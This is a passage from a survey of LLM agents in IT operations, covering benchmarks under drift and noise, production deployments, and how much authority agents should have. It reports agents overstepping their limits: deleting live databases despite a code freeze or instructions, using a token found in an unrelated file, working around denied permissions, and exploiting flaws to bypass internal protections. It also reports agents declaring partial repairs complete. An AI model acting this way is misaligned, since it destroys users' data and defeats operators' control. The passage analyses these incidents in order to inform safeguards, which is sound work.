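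A benchmark can include drift and remain reproducible if its builders control the change. They could fix $v_0$ and $v_1$ equally strictly, let them differ only in log format, and run every agent on both. Model fees are unlikely to prevent this. At the average costs that Fu and colleagues report, the 3,000 trials of Incident-Arena came to about $7,400, so repeating them on a second version would add about the same amount, plus the cost of the machines. The skilled work of building that version would probably cost more, since every fault must still appear, the reference solution must still work and nothing else can change by accident. A few recent benchmarks, including SREGym, NetArena, NIKA and FaulT-Bench, deliberately vary some of their conditions.

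## How much do results change when conditions are varied?

SREGym, NetArena, NIKA and FaulT-Bench each change something different that Incident-Arena holds fixed, so a lower score does not mean the same thing in each.

| Variation | At the checkout | In the control loop |
|---|---|---|
| Background noise | An unrelated program crashes and restarts during the investigation | More happens in the state $x_t$, but the rules $P$ and $O$ stay the same |
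| A different system | The agent starts work on another company's checkout | $P$ and $O$ are different, but the agent never learned the old ones |
| Unreliable input | A customer reports a fault that does not exist, or a log tool returns nothing | What the agent reads does not match $x_t$ |
| The same system later | The log format changes in June, and the agent still has its notes from March | $P$ or $O$ changes after the test, and what the agent learned no longer fits |

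Only the last is drift in the full sense, because an agent that starts fresh has nothing that can go out of date. Let $m$ stand for what an agent brings to a task, such as notes, instructions and runbooks, and write its success rate on version $v$ of a system as $s(a, m, v)$. If $m_0$ fits version $v_0$, the effect of drift is

$$s(a, m_0, v_1) - s(a, m_0, v_0).$$

An experiment with a different system measures $s(a, \varnothing, v_1) - s(a, \varnothing, v_0)$, where $\varnothing$ means that the agent carries nothing over. This difference can be zero even when drift has a large effect. For example, an agent might diagnose the old and new checkout equally well from scratch, but fail on the new one when it follows its runbook and clears a disk that no longer fills up.

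The other three variations still matter for drift because it often causes them. An upgrade can break a log tool, and a growing company will have more unrelated crashes at any given moment.

### Background noise

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping services running, using 90 incidents in live applications on Kubernetes. While an agent investigates, the benchmark can inject noise, meaning disturbances that are unrelated to the fault and clear up by themselves. Every five minutes it starts two at random, such as a crash of an unrelated program or a burst of network delay, and each lasts two minutes.

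Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, the repair agent with an undo function, and two programming agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each agent tried every incident three times without noise and three times with it, so each percentage below comes from 270 runs. An LLM graded the diagnoses by answering nine yes-or-no questions, and it agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 diagnoses. Programs checked mitigation, meaning whether the agent had restored the service.

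| Agent and model | Diagnosis, without → with noise | Mitigation | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% |

Noise lowered diagnosis scores by about ten points for three of the four combinations. The fourth, which used the weakest model, lost only two points, but it also started with the lowest score. Mitigation scores barely changed for three of the four, partly because agents can restore a service they have misdiagnosed. Differences of one or two points could easily be chance. Without noise, Claude Code restored the service in 54% of the runs in which its diagnosis was wrong, compared with 84% when it was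 right. A common remedy such as a restart sometimes happens to work, or the agent sees that the failure persists and tries something else.

Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 is the exception, losing 17 points in mitigation. It often ran out of time under noise. After a wrong diagnosis, it averaged 1.6 repair attempts, down from 3.8 without noise. Stratus depends on undoing failed repairs and trying again, so lost time probably hurts it more than the others.

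Clark and colleagues read the run records and found that all the agents took the first plausible anomaly for the fault. In one incident, a shop's front page lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code looked at the front page in any run. Stratus blamed another program's low memory limit, and Claude Code blamed the tracing software. In another incident, where the database password was wrong, one agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password as a possible cause, but then blamed a lack of memory.

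The kind of failure mattered more than the noise. Clark and colleagues took 34 of the 90 incidents from AIOpsLab and ITBench, wrote 43 similar ones, and added 13 of new kinds, including disk errors and several faults at once. Without noise, the share of runs with both a correct diagnosis and a successful mitigation fell from 63.7% on the older incidents to 17.9% on the new kinds for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, from 57.8% to 15.4% for Codex, and from 60.8% to 28.2% for Claude Code. (Clark and colleagues speak of differences of up to 40%, but the Stratus figures are 46 points apart.)

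However, 13 incidents is a small sample. Claude Code did better on them with noise (19 of 39 runs succeeded, or 48.7%) than without it (11 of 39, or 28.2%). Noise is unlikely to help an agent that much, so this reversal mostly shows how uncertain the figures for new kinds of failure are.

The case studies explain the low scores better than the percentages do. In one incident, a disk returned intermittent read errors, but no agent suspected the disk or suggested checking it in nine runs without noise. The agents instead blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or the application's error handling.

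Other incidents were metastable failures, in which a system stays overloaded after the cause of the overload has gone. Clark and colleagues made one by setting a service to give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times. A short burst of processor load then delayed the requests, and the retries kept the service overloaded after the burst had ended. These incidents combine a trigger, such as the retry setting, with a tight resource limit that produces no error message of its own. The agents usually found the trigger, but none connected it to the resource limit. Codex once found the limit but then dismissed the trigger. A company can drift into this state without changing any setting, because its traffic grows.

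SREGym's noise is simpler than the noise in a real company's systems. It does not include slow exhaustion of resources, partial network failures or erratic traffic. The largest application has 40 services, while large companies run thousands. The tested models date from early 2026, so today's scores would probably be higher.

### Freshly generated tasks

Zhou, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *NetArena*, replace the fixed list of tasks with a generator, which makes it possible to test an agent on thousands of tasks that no model has seen in training. The generator treats a network as a state $s$ and everything that can happen to it as an action $a$. A function $\mathcal{E}$ gives the next state:

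$$s_{t+1} = \mathcal{E}(s_t, a_t).$$

To make a repair task, the generator starts from a healthy network $s_0$ and applies randomly drawn faults, such as a wrong address on a randomly chosen link. The agent sees only the broken network and must restore it to a state equivalent to $s_0$. For a planning task, the generator draws a series of legitimate changes, applies them to find the correct end state, and describes the goal in words. Since the generator already has the correct state in both cases, nobody has to write an answer by hand.

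The agents work in an emulator, which runs a virtual network on ordinary computers. NetArena scores them on correctness, safety and latency. Correctness depends on the final state. Safety requires every state along the way to satisfy the constraints, so an agent that repairs one link and briefly cuts another is correct but unsafe. Latency is the time or the number of steps the agent needs.

The main result concerns the ranking of the agents. Zhou and colleagues estimate each success rate with the usual 95% interval,

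$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{N}},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate and $N$ the number of tasks. For an agent that succeeds half the time, this is plus or minus 9.8 points with 100 tasks and 1.4 points with 5,000. With small sets of 100 to 150 tasks, the intervals of different agents overlapped by up to 85%. With thousands of tasks, the overlap fell to zero. In the planning of data-centre capacity, an agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, a design called ReAct, was indistinguishable from two others on 100 tasks and clearly the best on 5,000.

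Testing on more tasks can also change which agent a company should prefer. On 150 tasks with faulty Kubernetes network policies, the same ReAct agent and another agent looked about equally correct and safe, but on 2,000 tasks the ReAct agent was noticeably less safe.

The scores are out of date, since the five agents ran on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, and average correctness was only 24%. The statistical point still holds, but the interval measures uncertainty only about tasks from this generator. Running 5,000 tasks instead of 100 therefore gives no more information about faults that the generator never produces.

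Zhou and colleagues trained copies of a small model on planning tasks, some on a single difficulty level and one on all three. The copy trained only on the middle level solved every task at that level but failed on the harder one, while the copy trained on all three got more than 96% right on each. Safety carried over better than correctness. An agent trained on a company's own past incidents may likewise fail when the incidents change.

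Zhou and colleagues list operational drift, missing measurements and hidden dependencies among the conditions that emulators have difficulty reproducing, and they do not claim that success in an emulator means an agent is ready for production. Fresh tasks prevent agents from relying on memorised answers, but every agent still starts with no experience of the network it is tested on.

### Larger networks

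Size is a simpler difference between systems. Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting*, introduce NIKA, which has 640 incidents in emulated networks, made from 54 kinds of fault. An incident consists of a network, a fault and a pattern of traffic, and each can vary while the other two stay the same. Three models tried a selection of 150 incidents twice, with the faulty device chosen at random each time:

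| Model | Noticed a fault | Located it | Found the root cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS:20B | 19.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% |

They then ran the agents on small, medium and large versions of four networks, with 11, 27 and 101 devices on average. The agents detected faults about equally often at every size, because the symptoms stayed visible. They were worse at locating faults and finding their causes in larger networks, because more devices could explain the same symptoms. The two GPT-5 models also read and wrote nearly twice as much text in the large networks.

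Companies often test agents in a small copy of their network. NIKA suggests that such a test is a fairly good guide to whether an agent will notice a fault in the full network, but overstates how well it will find the cause. The same would presumably be true of a test run before a network grew from 27 devices to 101 over several years. That growth would be drift, but the experiment cannot show its whole effect because the agents started fresh at each size, with no outdated map of the smaller network to mislead them. NIKA also tests only diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether repairs become riskier as networks grow.

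### Tickets that describe a fault wrongly

In all these experiments a fault exists, and the agent gets no false information about it. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the trouble ticket, the written report that starts an investigation. Its 200 scenarios use eight network topologies, five of them rebuilt from networks that practitioners had published for training. The ticket is accurate in 80 scenarios, names a healthy device as the source of the fault in 24, and gives the wrong cause in another 24. In the remaining 72, the ticket reports a fault in a healthy network.

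The three agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, a ReAct agent with GPT-5, and SADE, which adds diagnostic playbooks to Sonnet 4.6. Each tried every scenario three times. An LLM judge scored each diagnosis from 0 to 1, weighting accuracy 70% and the explanation 30%.

When a fault existed, inaccurate tickets had little effect on the agents' scores. The average score was 0.93 with accurate tickets, 0.96 when the ticket named the wrong device, and 0.91 when it gave the wrong cause. Faults such as a stopped program or a missing route leave evidence, and the agents followed it.

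On healthy networks, the average fell to 0.82. The agents usually confirmed that the reported symptom was absent, but then kept looking until they found a harmless oddity to present as the cause. SADE reported a fault in 24% of the runs in which it gave an answer, the ReAct agent in 16% and Claude Code in 11%. SADE and Claude Code use the same model, so SADE's playbooks probably gave it more ideas about what might be wrong. Tseng and several co-authors developed SADE themselves, which makes the result more believable.

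Tseng and colleagues then rewrote the 72 tickets about healthy networks in several styles, changing one feature at a time. The table gives results for four of these styles. The shares of false faults include only runs that ended with a diagnosis.

| Style of ticket | False fault, all agents | False fault, Claude Code | No diagnosis, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 17% | 11% | 8% |
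| Non-technical, certain of the cause | 16% | 7% | 17% |
| Non-technical, unsure of the cause | 35% | 51% | 43% |
| Also without addresses or device names | 47% | 74% | 49% |

The network was the same in every run, but Claude Code correctly reported it as healthy in about 82% of runs with the technical tickets and about 13% with the vaguest ones. Both percentages are out of all runs, including those without a diagnosis.

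Surprisingly, a ticket that was confidently worded but wrong did less harm than a hesitantly worded one. Tseng and colleagues explain that an agent can test and refute a definite claim, whereas a vague complaint contains nothing to refute. A person would probably ring the customer and ask which machine was affected, but the agents could not. Across the whole study, runs that ended without a diagnosis made up 9% of the runs but 23% of the cost.

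Drift could plausibly make tickets vaguer in the same sense, for example when customers still use a service's old name. FaulT-Bench does not test this, and it uses only tickets written for the benchmark because real ones are hard to obtain.

### Tools that return wrong results

An agent can ignore a bad ticket and inspect the system itself, but only through its tools. When Abuzakuk and colleagues made a log tool return an empty string, a standard ReAct agent's success at locating faults halved. Averaged over all types of task, however, the effect was small. The agent succeeded in 28.0% of attempts with working tools, 25.9% with the broken log tool and 28.6% when the metrics tool was broken instead. On detection, the easiest type of task, its success rose from 50.0% to 62.5% with the broken log tool. Abuzakuk and colleagues suggest that without the long logs the agent went straight to the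 metrics, which are shorter and clearer. With five runs per task, some of these differences may also be due to chance.

RIVA divides the work between two agents. The first generates and runs tool calls. The second draws conclusions, but only after $K$ different tools have checked the same property. For example, the first agent might read a program's logs once through the usual tool and once directly from the machine.

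| Agent | All tools correct | Broken log tool | Broken metrics tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, $K=1$ | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, $K=2$ | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, $K=3$ | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The improvement seems to come from the second check, although Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of it to the division of labour. With $K=1$ the work is still divided, but the score is no better than the single agent's. RIVA also scored higher with broken tools than with working ones, which is hard to explain except by chance or by the same effect of shorter input.

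With $K=3$, RIVA never finished a task, because AIOpsLab's tools do not offer three different ways to check the same thing.

Cross-checking also depends on two tools rarely being wrong in the same way, which is a reasonable assumption for random failures but less so for drift. Abuzakuk and colleagues describe a tool that looks up a machine's address in a list and tests whether the machine answers. If someone has reassigned the addresses, the tool reaches a different machine and reports no problem. A second tool that uses the same list will give the same wrong result, so agreement means little unless the tools get their information independently. A healthy reading from the wrong machine is also harder to notice than an empty string. Attackers who can write to a company's telemetry could also produce misleading readings on purpose.

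### The same system, months later

A literature search found no study that measures how well one operational agent works at several points over months, or before and after changes to the software it manages. Some studies come close in some respects.

*LLMs in Network Operations*, a 2026 post by Vieyra, describes a system that helps staff at a telecom operator diagnose faults. It had processed 132,096 events by 29 May 2026, while the network and its faults kept changing. The system retrieves playbooks for each class of fault, but additions to these playbooks were very uneven. Of 174 additions, 89% went to mobile-radio and power faults, which made up 72% of events. Faults in the fibre and cable-television networks had only generic playbooks for weeks, and no alert flagged this.

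A retrieval system could plausibly get worse this way without anyone noticing, but the evidence is weak. Vieyra is the only author, the data come from one site, and LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with LLMs. Because the study includes no deliberate changes and does not report accuracy before and after any change, it shows that the playbooks had gaps but not how many diagnoses were wrong as a result.

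*OpsAgent* (2025) has the best record from production. The computer maker Lenovo used this diagnostic agent on 10,492 incidents over 53 days, and the agent found the right component and cause in 84.09% of them. Engineers confirmed each diagnosis by repairing the fault. Accuracy was 97% on routine incidents, such as full disks, which made up about 70% of the total. It was 54% on the rest, which had ambiguous symptoms, incomplete evidence or several components involved, even though the agent could revise its answer up to three times.

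OpsAgent trains its model on confirmed diagnoses and stores short lessons from them, each filed under a set of symptoms. If a new lesson contradicts an old one with the same symptoms, the new one replaces it, because practices become obsolete. This rule is sensible, but the old lesson stays in place until the agent has solved a case in the new way.

*OpsAgent* reports that some incidents that first needed several attempts later needed only one. But it gives no weekly accuracy figures, and its 84% average over 53 days could reflect a rise from 78% to 90% or the reverse. In a laboratory experiment in the same paper, accuracy on unseen OpenRCA cases rose from 8.3% without training to 16.5% after training on 60% of the cases. However, the researchers split the cases at random rather than by date, so the agent learned from incidents that came after some of those in the test. The experiment can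 therefore show whether experience helps in a stable system, but not whether old experience helps later.

Other work tests changes in the agent while keeping its environment fixed. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reruns its own operations agent on archived incidents with different models and settings and tracks the results over time. This can reveal that a new version of the agent handles some kind of incident worse than before, but each incident stays as it was recorded. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tests how various kinds of agents deteriorate over many sessions as their memory fills up and is rewritten, using six models and ten memory systems. It finds that they deteriorate in several ways, but none of its results are specific to operations.

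Two surveys identify gaps in research on the long-term use of LLM-based tools. *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) lists models' ability to adapt as software evolves among the areas that need more research. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that a 12-participant trial of one tool for diagnosing agents does not establish any long-term effect on maintenance.

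So nobody can yet say how many points an agent loses in six months. The experiments on noise, tickets and tools measure some of what drift can cause, each separately and with an agent that starts fresh.

### Better models or better information

All of these problems may go away as models improve. GPT-5 found two and a half times as many root causes on NIKA as GPT-5-mini, and many of the failures on SREGym look like poor reasoning. The agent that blamed memory had already considered the password, and the agents that missed the faulty disk never asked about disks. The agents in FaulT-Bench could inspect the healthy networks but lacked a good rule for when to stop. Models have improved a great deal since these tests and will probably make fewer such mistakes.

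The opposite reading is that agents fail because they lack information, which a better model can't supply. This is certainly true in some cases. Suppose a slow checkout has two equally likely causes, and the only difference in the telemetry is that cause A makes 20 purchases an hour leave a telltale trace. An agent searches the last hour of traces. If it finds one of these, the cause is A. If it finds none, its best guess is B. When the company keeps one trace in a hundred, the best possible accuracy is

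$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\left(1 - 0.99^{20}\right) \approx 0.59.$$

If the company kept one in ten traces, the same calculation would give a limit of 94%. The cut in stored traces therefore lowers the limit to 59% for every model, however capable. An agent can exceed this limit only by obtaining more data, for example by making test purchases or switching on full tracing for a few minutes, and its permissions may not allow either.

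In most of the failures in these experiments, the information seems to have been available, but the agents did not look for it or did not use it. This may be partly because benchmark builders tend to exclude faults that leave no usable evidence, since they make bad test cases. Production systems contain more of these faults than benchmarks do.

Stronger models score higher under each condition, but they do not necessarily lose less when conditions get worse. On SREGym, noise lowered Stratus's score by 15 points with the stronger model and by less than one point with the weaker. A fair test would apply the same change to several generations of models and compare the losses, but none of these studies does that.

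*Your Agents Are Aging Too* uses a method that could separate the two explanations. When an agent fails, the researchers give it the correct entry from its own memory and, if it fails again, the original evidence. If the agent then succeeds, its memory had lost the fact. If it still fails, it could not use the information it was given. The same test could be applied to the faulty disk by showing the agent the disk's error record and asking again.

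Drift is harder to handle than either reading suggests because it often leaves an agent with information that looks complete but is wrong. An agent will investigate if it finds no runbook, but it has no obvious reason to doubt a clear one from January. A better model will help only if it checks the runbook against the system anyway.

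## What has happened in production, and how much authority should agents have?

Nobody has measured how much drift degrades a deployed agent's performance. However, several companies have described what they let their agents do, and there are public accounts of what happened when agents could change live systems.

### What operators let agents do

Most of the agents that companies describe in public investigate faults and leave the repairs to people. One detailed account, *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), comes from the team that runs the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's programming assistant. It describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when answers from one AI model were stalling halfway through. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and an agent began to investigate. Thirteen and a half minutes later, the agent had posted a diagnosis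 that narrowed the cause to a production bug or a change in capacity and linked each claim to the query behind it. The engineer on call only had to read the report and choose the next step.

Almost all of the agent's tool calls (96.9%) only read data. Its access to the company's cloud accounts is read-only, so it cannot restart a server or reverse a deployment there. It can write on tickets and draft code fixes or new alarm thresholds, but a person must review those drafts before they take effect. Engineers also review the playbooks it writes. In ambiguous cases, the agent asks models from three providers and treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence.

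The 96.9% figure describes the agent's workload but is a poor measure of its risk, because a single write can do more damage than thousands of reads. The team's stored lessons are another weak point. Software adds each engineer's correction to every later session, and Somarouthu reports that the software once accepted whatever text was pending as a lesson. A bad lesson leads a read-only agent to bad diagnoses, but an agent with write access might have made changes based on it.

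Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a similar arrangement for the system that tests the company's code before release. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. It usually proposes a fix as a code change, which an engineer reviews and deploys. But the team has another agent that sends a little traffic to a new feature, watches for problems, and turns the feature up or down by itself. This is closed-loop control over a very small set of actions, most of which an engineer can reverse with the same switch the agent uses. Anthropic publishes no results for this agent.

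Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, was more cautious in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London conference in March 2026 (Palcuie, 2026). Palcuie rated Claude as superhuman at reading logs and traces but found that it still confuses correlation with cause. According to a summary of The Register's coverage of the talk, Claude caught a fraud case that people would have missed, but it also mistook a broken cache for a shortage of capacity. A cache stores intermediate results so that servers need not calculate them again. When it breaks, the servers have more work to do for each request, and the graphs can look much as they would if customers had sent more requests. Adding servers may relieve the symptoms for a while. Palcuie also found that Claude's incident reviews read well but missed the deeper causes, and that it lacked the knowledge people build up by running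 a system for years.

Vendors make larger claims. On 2 December 2026, NeuBird presented a product in which an agent acts as incident commander, the person who coordinates the response to an outage. NeuBird's president said in an interview (Stevens, 2026, *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*) that the agent could build a security patch and help roll it out within milliseconds to seconds, subject to the customer's approvals. Nobody can read and approve a patch in milliseconds, so the figure must either exclude the time for human approval or assume that software approves the patch. The interview includes no measurements, and the outlet discloses that its video studio was a paid media partner of the event.

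AWS claims that customers and partners who tried its DevOps Agent before release saw up to 75% shorter repair times and 94% accuracy in finding root causes. Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of incidents. Lenovo's OpsAgent was right in 97% of routine incidents and 54% of the others. An agent with those two rates would score 94% overall if 93% of its incidents were routine, so the AWS figure alone does not show that its agent handles non-routine incidents any better than OpsAgent.

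### Diagnoses and fixes at one company

Engineers who use such agents seem to trust the diagnosis more than the proposed fix. Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) worked with an industrial partner to build ARGUS, a read-only diagnostic agent, and tested it on ten faults they injected into a test cluster. ARGUS identified the correct root cause every time. Two raters graded its reports, with an experienced engineer to settle disputes. Eight of the ten diagnoses and seven of the ten sets of fixes fully met the standard. Two sets of fixes failed outright, one because it was too vague to carry out and the other because it sent the engineer to a registry that did not hold the required software image.

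The experienced engineer also lowered four grades that both raters had agreed on. In one case, ARGUS advised checking the connection to a password store, although nothing in its evidence suggested a problem there. Such advice can seem competent to people who don't run the system.

Senja and colleagues then showed reports to six engineers at the partner company. All six used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis but questioned the recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it." They wanted ARGUS to earn more authority in stages, starting with a list of permitted commands, and none proposed full autonomy.

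This finding fits the results on R2Act, where models usually named the faulty service but often proposed an invalid repair. But the finding comes from a small study that ran each fault once. The six engineers all came from the company where the tool they were judging was developed, which may have made them more lenient.

### Damage from agents with write access

Replit sells a programming agent that can build and run a whole application. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was testing it during a code freeze, when nobody may change the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

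Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested the reported cause, a database shared between development and the live site. They built two offline copies of the project, one whose tests used the production database and one whose tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the production data in about half of the sessions with the first copy and in none of 15 sessions with the second. Without Replit's logs, the experiment cannot prove what happened in July 2025, but it shows that the shared database is enough to produce the same damage. The freeze did not prevent the damage because it was only an instruction to the agent and did not block its actions.

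Amazon and the press disagree about an interruption in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, as relayed by The Decoder, that engineers had let Kiro change a customer-facing system, that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the system was down for 13 hours. In its rebuttal, Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access rights). It describes the interruption as brief and limited to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also denies a second event that employees had described to the newspaper.

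The two accounts of the December event are more compatible than their tone suggests. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (Hart, 2026), published in The Verge, reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but that it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. Amazon is right that any tool or person could have misused those permissions, but a person who had them might well have found a less drastic way to make the change. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production. Anthropic's feature-switching agent also works with its engineer's permissions, so its credentials alone don't confine it to switching features.

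The most destructive of these incidents came in April 2026. Jer Crane, the founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, gave a routine task in a test environment to a Cursor programming agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account in ITPro, the agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it on its own initiative. According to Ticong's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (2026), it found an access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete the production database and its backups with one call to the cloud provider, Railway. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor.

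The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands, and it later wrote that it had broken its rules. This confession is weak evidence, because a model writes such text after the event and may describe its own actions incorrectly. Crane, quoted in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, mostly blames companies that connect agents to live systems before building adequate protection.

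In all three cases an agent did the damage itself, but in the clearest case of drift a person made the change. In March 2026, after reports that AI-written code had caused outages in its online shop, Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon maintains that the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let one user error spread too far.

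| Incident | Excessive permission | Model error | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes, development work could reach live data | Yes, the agent ignored the freeze | No sign of it |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Yes, on both accounts | Probably, if the press account is right | No sign of it, though nobody has explained how the role became misconfigured |
| Amazon's online shop, March 2026 | Partly, since one error could spread too far | Yes, the tool's advice was wrong | Yes, the wiki was out of date |
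| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes, one token could delete the data and the backups | Yes, the agent guessed what it was deleting | At most a trigger, if the mismatched credential had once been correct |

Excessive permission appears in every row, but drift clearly appears in only one. This may partly reflect what people look for after an outage. A deleted database and an overly powerful token are easy to find, but learning that a permission was reasonable a year earlier requires someone who remembers why the team granted it.

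The wider collection by Wang and colleagues follows the same pattern. In 62 of 72 incidents with real-world harm, there was no attacker, and the agent did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a shared database. When the researchers rebuilt 96 incidents, five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% when the hazard was absent. An agent had already gone wrong in each of these situations, so the rates don't measure how often agents cause damage in ordinary work.

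Severity is also hard to judge from such collections. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) rates nearly 60% of 547 incidents with programming agents as high or critical and links the worst of them to write access, but people rarely report harmless mistakes. Some reports are also wrong. In October 2026, TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* repeated one such report, but the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error.

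### The argument about first responders

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that companies are far too cautious with agents. Tane says operations work is built around the scarcity of human attention. Teams set alert thresholds high because each alert may wake an engineer, and they write runbooks so that someone who doesn't know the system can cope with it at night. Agents now write much of the code, so systems change faster, but people still have to work out what broke. Tane wants agents to take every alert first, investigate it, fix what they can, and call a person only for something "genuinely novel". Because agents' attention is less scarce, they could also follow up thousands of weak signals that teams now ignore. Tane is building a product based on this idea.

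Hochstein (2026) replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein expects agents to repair many incidents, but describes a scenario in which a complicated fault defeats them. Instead of calling anyone, the agents try a repair, make things worse and try again. People arrive late and have to understand the original fault, the effects of the failed repairs and the behaviour of the agents, which may still be making changes.

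This rests on a general argument about control systems. A controller has to be complex to handle many different situations, but people find a complex controller harder to predict, and its unexpected behavior contributes to the worst failures. Hochstein's examples include the crash of Air France flight 447. Better models may not help, because an agent can become more capable without becoming more like a human colleague. Hochstein cites security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal protections and finish their work.

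Bilal and colleagues would grant agents authority one level at a time, so they take neither side. Each increase would require stronger evidence, safeguards that the agent does not control, and a tested way to recover. In their view, the evidence for letting agents read and diagnose is now much stronger than the evidence for letting them change live systems.

Tane and Hochstein are closer on some points than the titles of their posts suggest. Tane wants most fixes to arrive as a proposed code change, with the evidence attached, for an engineer to accept or reject. But Tane's diagram of the process also allows "automation" to make the repair, and in Hochstein's scenario agents act without asking. They disagree mainly about whether an agent will stop when it should.

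### Can an agent recognise a new kind of fault?

The experiments mostly support Hochstein here. On SREGym, no agent suspected the faulty disk, and in Incident-Arena, agents usually declared partial repairs complete. In a milder example from real operations, ARGUS correctly reported that a program's image was missing, but a clean-up policy in a cloud account that ARGUS could not see had deleted it. Its report did not warn the engineer that the explanation was incomplete.

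Tane could reply that some of these models are already old, and that an agent can use better signals than its own confidence. One such signal, the Kiro team's three-model vote, should catch some unfamiliar faults, though three models given the same misleading graph may well reach the same wrong conclusion.

A team can also avoid relying on the agent's judgment by letting it repair only the known faults on a fixed list and sending everything else to people. About 70% of Lenovo's incidents were routine, so even a short list might spare engineers many calls. Such a list is vulnerable to concept shift, because a new fault can show the symptoms of a listed one and trigger the wrong repair.

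A stop rule is cruder but probably safer. Software outside the agent could call a person after two failed repairs or ten minutes, whichever comes first, and suspend the agent's write access until that person restores it. This would prevent most of Hochstein's scenario, in which people arrive late and fight the agents for control, but it would not prevent the first bad repair. It would also cause some unnecessary calls at night, including a few for incidents the agent was about to resolve.

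### Is human approval a real check?

People get used to approving changes, so requiring approval for each one may not be enough of a safeguard if agents can't reliably tell when a task is beyond their ability. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving instead of growing trust. Slides from a 2026 conference talk published by USENIX claim more bluntly that people rubber-stamp AI suggestions, but the slides give no sources for their figures.

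Even a user who reads an approval prompt carefully may miss the harm a command would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines reports of agents damaging files, concludes that users cannot reliably recognise what a tool call will do. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. An engineer who sees a command to delete a storage volume may not know that the volume also holds the backups. A better approval prompt would show which data is at risk and whether anyone could restore it.

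The engineers who judged ARGUS examined every fix critically, but they were looking at a new tool in an interview, with no outage in progress. If an agent's repairs are wrong 1% of the time, an engineer who handles 12 incidents a month, as one of the six did, will see a bad proposal about once every eight months. By the ninety-ninth good proposal, that engineer would probably be reading less carefully than at the first.

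Requiring the user's confirmation removed the harm for all five models in the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt. Approval can therefore prevent harm, but these were offline replications and did not test it with tired engineers.

When a system has drifted from its documentation, reviewers have to check the system itself to catch advice based on the old documentation. In Amazon's March incident, an engineer acted on bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated wiki. Checking the advice against the wiki wouldn't have exposed the error, because the wiki was its source. Peer review has the same limit if both reviewers consult the same page.

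Approval also covers only the requests that reach a person. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents tend to look for another route when someone denies them permission, and the agent at PocketOS found the token it used while working around an obstacle. Credentials that did not allow it to delete the database would have prevented the deletion even if no one was watching.

### Slow repairs and rare disasters

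Tane's strongest argument is that waiting for people has a cost too, and every minute of an outage counts. A rough calculation shows how rare an agent's serious errors would have to be. Suppose acting without a person saves $t$ minutes per incident, and with probability $q$ the agent causes an extra outage of $D$ minutes. The agent reduces total downtime if

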